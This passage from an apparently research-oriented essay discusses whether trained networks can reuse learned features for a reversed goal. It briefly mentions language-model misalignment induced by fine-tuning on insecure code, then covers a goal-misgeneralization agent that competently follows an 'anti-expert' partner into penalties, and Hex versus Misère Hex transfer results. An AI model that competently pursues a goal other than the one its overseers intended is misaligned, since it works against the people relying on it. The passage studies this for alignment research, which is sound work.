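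Reversing the misalignment also took little training. Wang and colleagues fully suppressed it in a model trained on insecure code by fine-tuning the model on about 200 harmless examples. This rapid recovery suggests that the features for good behaviour were still present, although fine-tuning could in principle have rebuilt some of them.

### An agent that follows the wrong guide

All of these language models were trained on varied text about good and bad conduct. The reward model and the toxicity predictor also produced explicit scores that someone could reverse. A narrow policy trained from scratch may have neither advantage, so the cases above are weak evidence about what it could reuse.

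An agent in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) is closer to that situation. It had to visit coloured spheres in a simulated three-dimensional world full of obstacles, and the correct order changed each episode. It gained reward for visiting the correct next sphere and lost reward for visiting a wrong one. During training, an expert partner often visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it and remember the order.

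In the test, the researchers replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a bad order. The agent kept following it and collecting penalties, even though its input included its recent reward, and did far worse than an agent that moved at random. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. These are different kinds of failure, because the agent with the anti-expert still navigated around obstacles and followed its partner precisely.

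The agent reused all its features and skills without further training, but they now served the opposite of the goal its reward was meant to teach. This was possible because skill at moving and following is useful for visiting the spheres in any order, good or bad.

To behave correctly, the agent would have needed to distinguish partners who can be trusted from those who can't, but that distinction was of little use during training. Shah's team mentions a proposal to train such agents with more varied partners, which would make the distinction useful. Training also included an extra loss for predicting the partner's position, so the objective directly rewarded some of the features that make following easy.

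The experiment doesn't show that the agent could pursue the reversed goal alone. Without a partner, it would have to work out the right order before it could avoid that order. Shah and colleagues also define a goal by behaviour, and say this doesn't require the agent to represent a goal internally. The agent may have had only a strong habit of following its partner, with no goal that could be replaced.

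### Hex with the winning rule reversed

Board games allow a more direct test, because the rules can stay the same except for who wins. In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a board of six-sided cells, and the first to connect their two opposite sides wins. In Misère Hex, the player who connects their sides loses.

*Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants* (Soemers, Mella and colleagues, 2021) is a large study of transfer between games that includes this pair. Each Hex network had about 222,000 weights, very few by current standards. A tree search used the network's two outputs, an estimate of who would win and suggested moves. The networks started from random weights and trained by self-play for 20 hours.

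The researchers moved each network to the other game and had it play 300 games against a network that had trained only on that game. They then trained the transferred network on the new game for 20 more hours and tested it again. In another version, they replaced the layers just before the two outputs with new random ones, then did the same training. The table gives the results on an 11 by 11 board.

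| Transfer | Wins without further training (%) | Wins after further training (%) | Wins after further training with new final layers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex to Misère Hex | 0 | 98.33 | 93.00 |
| Misère Hex to Hex | 0 | 45.33 | 41.00 |

Before further training, the networks won no games in either direction. A network trained on Hex presumably still played to connect its sides, which now lost the game. But a network that had learned nothing might also have lost every game, so the losses don't by themselves show that the networks were playing skillfully toward the wrong goal.

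Nobody tried reversing the sign of the network's estimate of who would win. That probably would not have been enough, because the estimate, like the stored values in the two-door example, is based on play continuing under the old goal.

After further training, the former Hex network won nearly every game of Misère Hex. This shows that 20 hours of training to win by connecting helped in a game where connecting loses. But the transferred network had trained for 40 hours in total and its opponent for only 20, so the result can't show that starting with Hex is better than spending all 40 hours on Misère Hex. Most of the benefit remained when the researchers replaced the final layers, so it came mainly from earlier ones. Those layers may represent which pieces are linked and how close each player is to connecting, which matters in both games.

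Soemers and colleagues replaced the final layers because the old ones might have produced poor games to learn from. Replacing them made little difference overall, and the old layers did slightly better in this pair. The need to unlearn old habits, which makes slow reversal hard to interpret in the psychological experiments, does not seem to have been a serious problem here.

Transfer in the other direction brought no clear benefit. The network that had begun with Misère Hex won 45% of its games of ordinary Hex. Perhaps 20 hours of training were already enough to play ordinary Hex well, leaving little to gain from earlier training. The Misère network may also have learned less that was useful elsewhere.

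The quality of the first training seems to matter. A network trained on a 19 by 19 Hex board won only 3.33% of its Misère Hex games after further training. It had lost every Hex game on its own board size to networks trained on 9 by 9, 11 by 11 and 13 by 13 boards, so it had probably learned little about Hex to begin with.

The same study contains a rough comparison with a new goal. In Diagonal Hex, only diagonal links between cells count, so a network must track a different kind of connection. A network trained on Diagonal Hex, then moved to ordinary Hex and trained further, won 6.33% of its games on the 11 by 11 board. When moved to Misère Hex instead, it won 23%. Both results are far below the 98.33% win rate of a network moved from ordinary Hex to Misère Hex, as one would expect if a network can reuse old distinctions for a reversed goal that it can't reuse for a new one.

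These results come from single training runs and vary a great deal. The researchers repeated the transfers from Diagonal Hex, this time adjusting for differences in network size. Both networks had the same number of weights, so the adjustment should have changed nothing, yet the result for ordinary Hex rose from 6.33% to 42.33%. The benefit of moving from Hex to Misère Hex is more reliable, because it also appeared with new final layers and for a network from the 9 by 9 board. That network won 93.67% and 96.33% of its games in the two versions.

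Soemers and colleagues retrained every layer, so their experiment doesn't show whether the features learned on Hex were already enough for Misère Hex. Testing that would require keeping those features frozen during transfer.
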